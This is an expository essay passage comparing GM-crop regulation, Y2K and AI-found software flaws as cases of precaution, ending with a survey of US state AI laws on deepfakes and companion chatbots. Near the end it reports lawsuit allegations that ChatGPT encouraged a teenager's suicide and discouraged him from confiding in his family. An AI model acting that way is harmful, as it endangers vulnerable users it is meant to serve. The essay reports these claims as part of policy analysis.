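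Regulation may also have caused some of the technical delay. The science writer Ed Regis blames rules based on the Cartagena Protocol, an international agreement on moving living GM organisms across borders. Countries negotiated the protocol in 2000, and *Risk appropriate science based innovation regulations* gives 2003 as the year it took effect. Rules based on it made field trials, where breeders discover poor yields, slow and expensive. The Philippines approved the rice for farmers in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in April 2024, citing disagreement among scientists about its safety. By then growers had a finished variety, so estimates of the harm from that decision depend much less on guesses about technical progress.

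The same is true of a cowpea that resists a destructive caterpillar. In 2017 Wesseler and colleagues estimated that each year's delay cost Nigeria $33 million to $46 million and led to between 100 and 3,000 deaths. The range for deaths is wide because researchers know little about the link between cowpea harvests and child mortality. Nobody can identify the individual victims, as with the deaths from coal plants that reactors might have replaced.

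### The case for precaution

The precautionary principle is the rule that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off protective measures. The usual source is the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference. The declaration's version applies to threats of "serious or irreversible damage" and calls for cost-effective measures, as Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* recounts.

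Irreversibility can justify waiting even when a technology looks worthwhile on average. Suppose a crop offers benefits worth 100 but has a 10% chance of causing permanent damage worth 500. Releasing it now is worth 50 on average. If a study could first show whether the damage would occur, and the delay used up 10 of the benefits, waiting would be worth 81 on average, because there is a 90% chance that the crop is safe and still offers 90. If the delay used up 60, waiting would be worth only 36. In this example, waiting makes sense as long as the delay uses up less than about 44 of the benefits.

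The argument was much stronger in 1998 than it is now. Farmers had grown GM crops commercially for only a few years, and living plants can reproduce and cross with wild relatives, so a mistake might have been hard to undo. By 2010 the European Commission had summarised 130 research projects it had funded over 25 years, and concluded that GM crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. The approval rules barely changed for another 16 years, and the need for more information can't easily justify that delay.

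Some of the predicted problems did occur. More than 50 species of weed have evolved resistance to the weedkiller glyphosate, partly because farmers who grew crops that tolerate it relied on it year after year. The agricultural economist Charles Benbrook calculated that such crops had added 239 million kilograms to American herbicide use by 2011, about four times the weight of insecticide that Bt crops had saved. Weight is a crude measure, since glyphosate is less toxic than many of the chemicals it replaced, but resistant weeds have led farmers to use some of those chemicals again. This is good evidence for regulating weedkiller tolerance, but it has little bearing on a crop with extra vitamins.

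Many opponents cared less about safety than about who would control food. In the late 1990s three companies had about half of the GM seed market. Patents can stop farmers from saving seed and small breeders from using each other's plants. But expensive approvals concentrate the market further by excluding small companies and public institutes. The new EU law deals with patents more directly, through a voluntary code on fair licences and a formal review that begins a year after the first products go on sale.

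Consumers may also want to avoid GM food for religious or environmental reasons, or simply because they dislike it. *Regulating Gene-Edited Crops*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that American shoppers would pay 20% more to avoid GM ingredients, and that sales of food labelled as non-GM rose from $12.9 billion in 2012 to $21.2 billion in 2016. A rule meant to respect such choices should depend on the breeding method. A label would serve this purpose at much lower cost than a ban or years of safety studies, though it may make people think the food is dangerous.

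### Does the principle forbid everything?

Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strict precautionary principle gives no guidance. If it forbids any action that might cause serious harm, it forbids growing GM crops, which might damage the environment, and it also forbids banning them, which might leave people hungry or malnourished. People think the principle gives an answer only because they notice one of these dangers and overlook the other. Which one they notice depends partly on the availability heuristic and partly on a belief that nature is kind and that danger comes from human interference.

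Defenders of the Rio version can fairly reply that it only stops officials from using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. It doesn't prohibit everything that might be harmful, and its condition that measures be cost-effective lets officials consider the costs of a ban. Read this way, the principle doesn't contradict itself, but it is fairly weak, because anyone who weighs costs and benefits properly already includes uncertain harms.

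The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) argues that decision-makers should choose the option with the least bad worst case, but only when they have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what they can already secure, and face outcomes they could not accept. By this rule, Europe's caution about GM crops in the late 1990s was arguably reasonable, because well-fed people had little to gain from cheaper soya. The rule does not support delaying Golden Rice in places where children go blind from a lack of vitamin A.

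Nassim Nicholas Taleb and colleagues (2014) argue that GM crops are among the few technologies that threaten ruin, meaning irreversible global harm. Small risks of ruin add up. If each new crop had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a global catastrophe, a thousand crops would bring the total to about 10%. No benefit could make up for that risk, and a clean record so far would be weak evidence of safety, as it is for any rare catastrophe.

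The arithmetic is correct, but the argument also requires a reason to believe that the chance is anywhere near 1 in 10,000 and that it is higher for GM plants than for others. Taleb and colleagues say that conventional breeding proceeds slowly and locally, so mistakes stay small. But breeders have released thousands of varieties with random mutations, some across whole continents, and European law exempts them from its GM rules. Anyone who accepts the ruin argument should want to regulate those plants as well, or explain why an inserted gene is more likely to destroy an ecosystem than a random mutation.

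### Grotto's comparison with AI

Andrew Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official, compares GM organisms with AI in *Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance* (2019). He opens with a description of GM organisms that could easily be one of AI. In his account, the technology has just reached the market after a long wait, comes mainly from American companies and promises longer lives and less poverty. Most scientists and policymakers consider it safe, but a few commentators warn of planet-wide catastrophe, and science fiction has long portrayed it as the villain.

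The comparison suggests that experts' confidence and large promised benefits are not enough to win public acceptance. European consumers rejected GM food although most scientists thought it safe, and the United States' victory in a trade dispute did not change this. A law that covers AI systems trained with more than a certain amount of computation resembles a rule about breeding methods, because both use how something was made as a proxy for what it can do. Such a proxy is easy to check at first, but it may fit the hazard less well as techniques change, as happened when gene editing arrived under a directive written in 2001.

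The analogy between GM crops and AI is weakest when it comes to expert opinion. Fear of GM food was strongest among the public and weakest among plant scientists, whereas many of those who warn of catastrophe from AI are AI researchers. A government can cite the National Academies' findings to dismiss fear of GM food as a layperson's mistake, but it cannot dismiss concern about AI the same way. The researchers' concern doesn't prove that AI is very dangerous, but it makes GM crops a poor reason to assume that the danger is small.

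Consumers also get more from AI than they did from the first GM foods. *Go Mobilize* (2023) notes that those foods were slightly cheaper but otherwise offered shoppers very little, whereas more than a quarter of the public already used AI every day. Sentience Institute finds that people have consistently supported medical biotechnology more than GM food, which fits the idea that visible benefits make people more tolerant of risk. A European-style boycott therefore seems less likely for AI, even if many people tell pollsters they are worried.

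Europe could also refuse GM crops on its own. A ban on planting GM maize in Italy works regardless of what farmers plant in Iowa, and few governments thought that falling behind in GM crops would endanger their security. An AI model, however, can serve users in any country, and governments increasingly describe AI development as a race between the United States and China. A country that restricts AI may therefore give up more than Europe did and still be exposed to systems built elsewhere.

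## Y2K: why successful prevention can look like overreaction

Nobody disputed that the Y2K fault existed. Programmers knew what caused it, when it would cause failures and how to repair it, much more than anyone knew about the dangers of GM crops in 1998. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. People have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or a disaster was never likely.

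### The fault and its repair

Computer memory was expensive in the 1960s, so programmers saved space by storing only the last two digits of a year. *New Initials, Old Issues* (Loeb, 2026) gives the example of a program that calculates the age of someone born in 1950. In 1999 it subtracts 50 from 99 and correctly gets 49. In 2000 it subtracts 50 from 00 and gets −50.

The program might then carry on normally because nothing important relied on the age, fill a database with wrong numbers, or stop working. Loeb thinks it was almost impossible to predict which of these a particular system would do.

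Other shortcuts made prediction harder. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, describes personal computers that would reset themselves to 1 April 1980, and programs that used the year 99 to mark the end of a file. Some programmers had forgotten that 2000 was a leap year. Many companies didn't have an up-to-date copy of the code they were running. Thomas, who led Deloitte's international Y2K work, once spoke to 60 IT directors from a large British group, and none was confident that they could rebuild the group's key systems without introducing errors.

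Organisations therefore had to test their systems, often by setting the clocks forward. When Chrysler did this at a car plant in 1997, the security system shut down and nobody could get in or out. A Swedish nuclear utility tried it in 1998, and the computers shut down the reactor.

The usual repairs were simple in principle. Programmers could expand every year to four digits, or have the program read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and everything else as the 1900s. The second method was cheaper but would stop working in 2020. Companies could also buy a new system.

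Y2K was unusually easy to understand because it had a fixed date, a known cause and a known repair. The main exception was embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts and oil rigs. Engineers had trouble finding them all, and estimates of how many would fail varied enormously. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2–3% to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, test results suggested 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower.

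The food manufacturer Kraft checked 832 industrial controllers for Y2K faults. Thomas reports that about 83 of them used dates and 4% of those, or about three controllers, had a fault. Kraft considered all the faulty controllers critical because a failure could leave food undercooked, and it could not have known which ones were faulty without checking the rest.

### What it cost and what still failed

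*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts American Y2K spending at about $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. The total came from the Commerce Department. Two research firms gave higher figures of $134 billion and $150–225 billion.

Estimates of the worldwide cost ranged from about $300 billion to more than $600 billion, and their sources are weak. The often repeated $500 billion figure came from a *Newsweek* journalist. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, which the same committee had published in early 1999, gave the highest figure, a forecast of $674 billion for 20 countries. Many organisations assumed repairs would cost $1 per line of code. Thomas says automatic tools eventually cut this to a few pennies a line, so estimates that kept the old price may be much too high.

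Some systems failed anyway. Most of the failures were trivial, such as a $91,250 bill for a video that a New York shop's computer listed as 100 years overdue. Others caused inconvenience. A computer fault at a bank caused a one-day delay to $50 million in payments from Medicare, the American health programme for older people. Hong Kong police found that all 18 of their breathalysers had stopped giving results, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center's *IY2KCC Summary Report on Y2K Glitches Experienced Worldwide* (2000). An apartment building in South Korea lost its heating and hot water.

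A few failures were potentially much more serious. The Center, which the United Nations had helped to set up, warned hospitals on 3 January that some kidney dialysis machines were not disinfecting themselves properly, though it knew of no injuries. The Pentagon lost the ability to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, which Thomas attributes to a mistaken repair. From January 2000, a program used by nine hospitals in Britain miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. As a result, more than 150 women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. The fault was discovered only after a health visitor noticed an unusually high number of babies with the condition.

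These reports are an unreliable guide to the total number of faults. Organisations had little reason to publicise faults they had quickly fixed, and the Senate committee noted that 32 countries officially reported none even though reliable news services had found some. The committee's long list may overstate the total, because the committee could not verify that every incident was due to Y2K. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) reports that participants at a January 2000 conference of Y2K managers classified 80% of failures as insignificant and 4% as causing significant interruptions.

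### A quiet night as evidence

The preparedness paradox is that successful prevention makes a danger look as if it had never been serious. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet’s Paradox* (2025) gives the example of warnings in the 1980s that damage to the ozone layer would cause skin cancer. The cancers did not appear, partly because governments responded with the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that cut the chemicals responsible. A critic nevertheless cited the warnings as an exaggerated prediction.

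After repairs, we would expect a quiet night whether the danger had been large or small, so a quiet night is very weak evidence that the repairs prevented a disaster. Someone who wasted money on a harmless fault could also take credit for the lack of disaster.

Suppose we initially think the danger was equally likely to be large or small. If it was small, there is a 99% chance of a quiet night whatever anyone does. If it was large, there is a 90% chance of a quiet night with thorough repairs but only a 10% chance without them.

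| Where the night was quiet | Chance of quiet if danger was large | Chance of quiet if danger was small | Probability that danger was large, after seeing quiet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country with thorough repairs | 90% | 99% | 48% |
| Country with no repairs | 10% | 99% | 9% |
| Country with an even chance of repairs that outsiders missed | 50% | 99% | 34% |

A quiet night in a country that prepared little for Y2K changes our opinion of the danger far more than one in a well-prepared country, which barely changes it. This comparison is much weaker if the apparently unprepared country made repairs that outsiders did not know about. Most of the argument about Y2K is about whether countries like Italy really did so little.

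### Italy, Russia, South Korea and small firms

Forecasters expected serious trouble in countries that had started preparing late. In the third quarter of 1998, the consulting firm Gartner predicted that at least one critical system would fail in 33% of companies and government agencies in Italy and South Korea, and in 66% of those in Russia. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. These countries had only scattered failures, such as incorrect dates in the computers of two Italian courthouses.

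The forecasts were also too high for the best-prepared countries. Gartner had predicted critical failures in 15% of organisations in the United States and Britain, but nothing on that scale became visible there. The forecasters seem to have overestimated the danger, underestimated the repairs, or both.

Italy is the most useful comparison because it was a rich country with plenty of computers. Its official Y2K committee first met in February 1999. But when the government's coordinator began contacting the main utilities, they replied that they had already fixed the problem. Umpleby explains that multinational companies had been working with Italian utilities and important businesses, and apparently nobody had told the government.

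Spending figures also suggest that Italy did a good deal of work. Thomas quotes estimates that Italy spent $2.5 billion on Y2K in 1999, or $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. Telephone lines are a rough substitute for the number of computer systems, which nobody had counted. The comparison probably understates the difference, because the United States had started earlier and spent most of its money in other years. Even so, Italy belongs closer to the third row of the table than to the second.

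In the spring of 1999, the systems that monitored Russia's nuclear reactors could not handle the new dates. Umpleby reports that American and European organisations helped Russian engineers repair essential equipment, while staff ran some fossil-fuel power plants by hand. Russia may have neglected many ordinary office systems, but it took precautions with its reactors.

The Senate committee's early figures suggest that South Korea had not ignored the problem, although The Conversation mentions it as another country that critics thought had done little. Work was in progress on an estimated 68% of South Korean systems, compared with 83% in the United States. The committee warned that such figures were imprecise.

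Small firms are better evidence that the danger was limited. Many of the more than 23 million small firms in the United States had made no preparations, yet small firms reported few serious problems when they reopened in January. The President's council on Y2K replied that they had probably fixed faults quickly without telling anyone. It pointed to surveys from before the new year, in which more than 70% of companies had already had a Y2K fault, almost always without the public noticing. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that fixing systems after they failed was often good enough.

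### Quiggin's case that most of the money was wasted

The Australian economist John Quiggin was one of the few people who publicly doubted the danger before 2000. He later argued in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that organisations should have repaired their most critical systems in advance and adopted a policy of "fix on failure" for the rest. On this view, most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted.

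Part of the argument is that computers often go wrong, so businesses already had ways to cope with wrong bills and broken payroll systems, and engineers generally gave dangerous equipment independent backups. Embedded chips were also unlikely to depend on the date for anything essential, because changing a battery often resets a device's clock, and a device that a wrong date could disable would already have failed.

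Quiggin also thought events in 1999 should have settled the matter. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year in 1999, so their computers were already handling the new dates. Gartner expected 35% of all failures to occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since no critical system had failed in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero.

This was good evidence against a general collapse but weaker evidence against a few serious failures. If one critical failure was expected in 1999, there was still a 37% chance of seeing none, and about two more would have followed in 2000. Organisations had also repaired many systems by 1999, so even that year's record does not show what would have happened without the repairs.

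Quiggin's explanation of why so few people objected is more persuasive. A manager who recommended waiting might save the company some money but would take the blame, and perhaps face a lawsuit, if anything failed. Spending too much carried almost no risk for the manager, because a quiet new year would look like success. Quiggin thinks this is why the English-speaking countries, where people can more easily sue for negligence, did the most to prepare.

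Other businesses added to the pressure. By 1997 most audit firms had warned clients that they would need proof their critical systems would work in 2000. Thomas says some suppliers exploited this by refusing to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, so that customers would have to replace it. Individual sums were often small enough to escape scrutiny. Umpleby reports that repairs usually cost less than 1% of an organisation's revenue, and that managers could spend the money first and adjust their budgets later.

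Afterwards, hardly anyone checked whether the money had been well spent. Australia's effort cost an estimated A$12 billion, but the official report on it was 17 pages long and contained no cost-benefit analysis.

### Which spending was worthwhile

The Senate committee concluded that the effort was justified, because evidence from 1998 and early 1999 had shown the risks of inaction to be "too dire to justify a lesser effort". The committee had spent almost two years urging people to do this work, so it was partly judging itself. But the committee is right that officials have to decide with the information they have. Someone who believed in 1998 that 2–3% of embedded chips would fail had good reason to look for the faulty ones. This defence is weaker for money that organisations committed in late 1999, after tests had shown how rare such failures were.

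Defenders of Y2K spending have several explanations for why countries that spent less had few problems, and these justify different parts of the spending. Poor countries depended less on computers, which helps to explain why little happened there. This hardly applies to Italy, and Quiggin adds that less advanced countries should have had more of the old mainframes in which the fault was most common.

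Late repairs explain more about Italy and Russia. The Senate committee thought that forecasters had underestimated how much work countries did in the last two months of 1999, though some of that work was only setting clocks back. Late repairs imply that the fault was worth fixing, but they also suggest that early starters paid too much, since better tools had made repairs cheap by 1999. Starting late would still have been risky for a company with thousands of critical systems and a fixed deadline.

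The tools were cheap for latecomers partly because others had paid to develop them. The Conversation argues that software patches spread around the world and protected people who had done nothing. Quiggin replies that Australia could then have waited for the patches too. That might have worked for Australia alone, but if every country had waited, there would have been no patches to copy. Since a supplier has to write a patch only once, the benefit to others justifies the work of suppliers and the first companies to test their equipment, but not thousands of offices each checking the same model of fax machine.

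The case for repairing critical systems in advance is strong. The UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000) reports that the Ministry of Defence had about 1,700 critical systems at risk. Of these, 35% needed repairs and 18% needed major work. The tax authority spent £30 million and estimated that a failure could have cost up to ten times as much. On those figures, the repairs were worthwhile if the chance of such a failure without them was at least 10%.

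Fixing a system after it fails also works badly sometimes. A team that can repair five faults a week would need 20 weeks to fix 100 that appeared on the same night. A software engineer who had worked on laboratory systems told Quiggin that a failure there would quickly create a backlog of urgent tests, and that the samples would spoil. Some faults also go unnoticed, as the one in the Down's syndrome tests did, so nobody knows to fix them.

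In *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, and in replies to its readers, Quiggin agreed that the repair of critical systems in large organisations was a success, but objected to treating everything else with the same urgency. Quiggin had been on the board of a government organisation that mainly wrote reports, and whose official instructions included checking the microwave ovens. Such spending is the easiest to criticise, because the devices were unlikely to fail and a failure would have done little harm.

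Spending on new computers is harder to classify. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Lessons of Y2K* (1999) reports that the bank spent $17 million on its own preparations, about $7,000 per employee, and that many organisations replaced old systems instead of repairing them. In *The misallocation of scepticism* (2006), Quiggin, writing as John Q, conceded that the money spent on new computers was not all wasted but objected that companies had scrapped valuable equipment too soon. Companies would have replaced most of it eventually, so only the cost of replacing it early should count as a cost of Y2K.

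Nobody has worked out how much of the $100 billion went to each of these uses. Quiggin has shown that a good deal of it was probably wasted, but we can only guess whether most of it was.

### Software flaws found by AI in 2026

In 2026 several people compared Y2K with a sudden rise in the number of software security flaws that AI could find. On 7 April the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) reported that the company shared it with more than 40 organisations through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could repair the flaws before attackers had similar tools.

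The programmer Willison (2026) supported this decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. By May, governments had met with banks to discuss the danger and the White House was considering rules on the release of new models, but some security experts told reporters that the response was overblown, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that early users still needed people to direct the models and check their results.

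A quiet first month could not show that the restriction was unnecessary, because the restriction was meant to keep things quiet. Sceptics therefore compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, a model from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, and said the two had performed about equally well on a range of security tests. If so, GPT-5.5 could serve as a comparison case, as Italy did in the argument about Y2K.

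*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Chauvin, Barry and colleagues, 2026), published in June by the research group Epoch AI, examined the dispute. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw. Mythos Preview was also well ahead of GPT-5.5 at this, which makes GPT-5.5 a poor comparison. Epoch AI could not tell whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws, because Project Glasswing had uncovered a great many but people were also spending much more money on looking for them.

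A rise in the number of known flaws is also hard to interpret. Suppose people recorded 50,000 flaws one year and 100,000 the next, and attackers exploited only 1% of them in both years. The number of exploited flaws would double, from 500 to 1,000, even though the low percentage may sound reassuring.

However, a higher count would not mean that software had become less safe. The flaws existed before anyone recorded them, and finding a flaw is the first step towards repairing it. If attackers use only a small share of flaws, companies should first repair those attackers are most likely to use, much as Quiggin wanted organisations to start with their critical systems.

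Dash (2026), in *Y2K 2.0*, points out two ways the new problem is harder. In the 1990s, organisations knew what kind of fault to look for and when it would cause trouble, but now they do not know which of their systems are vulnerable or when someone will attack them. Without a deadline, repairs are easier to postpone, and there will be no single day when everyone can see whether the work succeeded.

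Unlike the Y2K bug, an attacker may also search for the one computer that a company forgot to repair, using the same AI tools as the company. In June the cybersecurity agencies of five allied countries, including the United States and Britain, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026) explains in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the agencies no longer thought they could keep such abilities from attackers. If so, a restriction like Anthropic's can only allow more time for repairs.

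Dash expects some intruders to break into systems and wait before acting, so a quiet period would be even weaker evidence of safety than it was in January 2000. Researchers may learn more by comparing organisations that made repairs promptly with similar ones that did not, although attackers do not choose their targets at random, which could bias the comparison.

### Dull dependence on infrastructure

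Loeb uses Y2K to make a different point about AI. People who worry about human extinction or total surveillance may overlook how banks, telephone networks and oil companies are coming to depend on AI in ordinary ways. The two-digit year was also an ordinary technical choice. American standards from 1968 and 1971 allowed it because it was efficient, and 30 years later it affected people who had never used a computer. Similarly, someone who refuses to use AI may still depend on a bank or power company that uses it.

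Y2K is good evidence that a dull technical decision can create a weakness in thousands of systems at once. It is much less useful for judging how likely the dramatic scenarios are, and Loeb agrees that we cannot use it to predict whether AI will end the world.

The history also suggests that dramatic stories can draw attention to dull problems as well as distract from them. The computer scientist Robert Bemer published a sober warning about two-digit years in 1971 and a clearer one in 1979, with little effect. Large sums became available only in the second half of the 1990s, when newspapers were predicting power cuts and vanished bank accounts. Thomas thinks some exaggeration was necessary to make people act. If so, stories about an unlikely collapse helped secure money for useful repairs to tax and defence systems, as well as for much pointless checking.

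## AI laws aimed at visible harms

American states have passed hundreds of AI laws since 2023. Many address harms that are easy to picture, such as a faked nude photograph of a classmate or a teenager's suicide after months of talking to a chatbot. If legislators were responding mainly to notorious cases, they would neglect harms that never make the news, such as software that rejects slightly too many loan applicants. The record partly fits this pattern, but some of the most visible harms are also common, and some of the laws cost very little.

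### What gets into the news

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects reports of AI causing harm or nearly doing so. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), also from the OECD, sorts the results into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes' share of the coverage grew and others' shrank, while coverage of a third group came and went, as one would expect when a single scandal or election produces a burst of stories.

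These shares don't measure rates of harm, because they also depend on how many cases newspapers report. Suppose a harm affects 100 people a month and newspapers report 5% of the cases. If a famous lawsuit then leads editors to report 15%, the monitor will record three times as many incidents, although the number of victims has not changed.

Trends in AI incidents also depend on what the incidents are compared with. The OECD notes that they seem to be getting more attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. If coverage of incidents doubles while AI news as a whole triples, for example, the incidents' share falls by a third.

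Hand-compiled databases have a similar problem. Between February and April 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) added 109 incidents, many of them older events that an editor found by searching Balkan news and fact-checking sites. Its next batch contained a cluster from Kosovo because reports of manipulated media around an election had prompted the editor to work back through local coverage. The AI Incident Database warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. According to TIME, researchers are trying to interpret the data with methods borrowed from disease surveillance, where officials have long had to allow for unreported cases.

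Some harms produce no event to report. If a lender's software wrongly rejects one in 200 of a million applicants, 5,000 people lose a loan, but each sees only an ordinary rejection letter. Incident data can show that a harm exists and how it happened, but it tends to miss harms of this kind, however large.

### What the states enacted

State legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and passed 144 of them, up from 99 the year before, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy*, from the legislative tracking firm MultiState. Nearly half of the new laws, 67, restricted making or sharing deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. Another 28 put duties on companies that develop or use AI, and 22 covered only government use of AI. The remaining 27 imposed no duties; some, for example, set up study committees or allowed tests of driverless cars.

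Other trackers give very different totals because they define an AI law differently. MultiState counts laws on facial recognition, driverless cars and education budgets (*2025 Enacted AI Laws*, 2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted only measures likely to affect private companies directly, and found 20. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later*, put the total at roughly 100.

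In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026), director of New York University's Center on Technology Policy, reported 109 AI laws and 28 data-centre laws by 1 July. The National Conference of State Legislatures had counted 280 AI laws for the year by late November, according to Niparko's *AI Regulation in 2026* (2026).

| Who counted | Period | Laws enacted |
| --- | --- | --- |
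| MultiState, in *2025 State of State AI Policy* | 2025 | 144 |
| New York University, in Brennen | 2025 | 159, plus 37 on data centres |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 2025 | 20 |
| New York University, in Brennen | To 1 July 2026 | 109, plus 28 on data centres |
| National Conference of State Legislatures, in Niparko | 2026, to late November | 280 |

The university, which used the same definition for both years, found that states were slightly behind their pace of the previous year, when they had passed 121 AI laws by the same date. Comparing MultiState's 144 with the Conference's 280 would wrongly suggest that lawmaking had nearly doubled, because the two counts use different definitions.

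The subjects of AI legislation changed more than its pace. Companion chatbots, which hold ongoing, often personal conversations with users, became the most common subject. In 2025, only California and New York had passed laws on them. By July 2026, states had passed 14 more, eight in states fully controlled by Republicans and six in states fully controlled by Democrats. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) eventually listed about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states.

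States retreated from broad rules against algorithmic discrimination, in which software treats one group of people worse than another. Colorado passed the first such law in 2024, requiring companies to assess the effects of AI systems used in important decisions and to manage the risks. In May 2026, before those duties took effect, the state replaced them with rules focused on notice and disclosure. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the startup lobby group Engine, calls this the biggest story of the year's legislative sessions.

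This is the best evidence that legislators favour harms they can picture. A rejected job applicant rarely learns that software treated other people better, so there is seldom a known victim to testify or name a law after. But there are other explanations. The Colorado law faced a federal lawsuit, which the Justice Department joined, and a court had paused its enforcement. In December 2025 President Trump had also ordered officials to challenge burdensome state AI laws, while exempting laws on child safety and data centres. Brennen thinks the order may have steered states towards those two subjects, though both would have attracted a lot of attention anyway.

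Legislators also addressed some mundane harms. At least six of the new laws in 2026 restrict how health insurers use AI, and several others limit software that charges different customers different prices. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes two bills that the California legislature passed. One would bar employers from firing workers solely on a computer's recommendation, and the other would require developers to look for bias in software that advises doctors.

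The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead sets its most detailed rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and school admissions, where the harm is mostly statistical. Its rules for deepfakes and chatbots are much shorter, and mainly require companies to label deepfakes and to tell people when they are talking to a machine. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026), a law firm's tracker, reported in May that negotiators had agreed to modify and simplify parts of the Act before most of it took effect in August. Rules for less visible harms therefore ran into trouble on both sides of the Atlantic, in Europe partly because they are hard to write.

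### Deepfakes

Deepfakes are a highly visible harm, and they also appear to be common. In a 2025 survey by the child-safety organisation Thorn, about one in 17 Americans aged 13 to 20 said that someone had made a fake nude image of them. If that is roughly right, more than a million young people have been victims. The survey relied on self-reports, and some respondents may have been wrong about how the image was made, but even a tenth as many victims would be a serious problem.

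Political deepfakes have attracted at least as much alarm, with less evidence of harm. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 deepfakes from elections in 2024 and found that half were not meant to deceive. Most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI. This suggests that AI had added little to ordinary political lying, though a damaging fake remains possible in a future election.

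Legislators moved in the direction this evidence supports. Many states passed laws on political deepfakes before the 2024 election, whereas the 2025 laws overwhelmingly concerned sexual deepfakes, according to MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025). Since May 2026, federal law has also required platforms to remove sexual images published without consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours.

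These laws are also fairly cheap. Most punish the person who makes or spreads the image, so they cost law-abiding companies nothing. A victim can recognise and report the image, and a court can see it. Enforcement is harder when the culprit is anonymous or abroad, which is one reason newer laws make platforms take images down. The number of deepfake laws therefore seems to reflect 50 legislatures each closing the same gap more than a misjudgement.

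### Companion chatbots

Two deaths did much to bring about the chatbot laws. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a character on the app Character.AI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing suicide at length with ChatGPT. Both families sued. The Raines alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, denied responsibility, saying that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk for years. Seven more lawsuits against the company followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides.

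By September 2026 twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, nine of which take effect in 2027. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) identifies several common themes: telling users that they are talking to AI, protecting minors, responding to crises and not posing as a licensed professional. On 10 September California went further with "Adam's Law", named, like Megan's Law, after a victim whose case is widely remembered. It requires operators to assess the risks to children, submit to independent audits and limit by default how long a child can chat.

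It is much harder to say how many people chatbots harm. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This figure measures how many people bring such thoughts to a chatbot, and many of them would have had those thoughts anyway.

Some chatbot users would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect. The world's suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year, which implies roughly 72,000 suicides a year among 800 million people. If chatbots raised or lowered that rate by 1%, they would cause or prevent about 720 deaths a year, too few to stand out in national statistics. Only an increase would lead to lawsuits, because nobody can identify the people whose suicides a chatbot prevented.

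Research has not settled whether chatbots help their users more than they harm them. In a 2024 study by Bethanie Maples and colleagues, 3% of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The students had chosen to use the app, and the study had no comparison group. A four-week experiment by researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published in 2025, followed 981 adults. Those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end, but participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse.

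The individual cases provide evidence that population studies do not. Nobody can trace a particular cancer to Three Mile Island, but a court can read what a chatbot wrote to a teenager who later died. The transcript can show that the chatbot behaved in a way no competent adult would have and that the company could have prevented this, although it cannot prove that the teenager would otherwise have lived.

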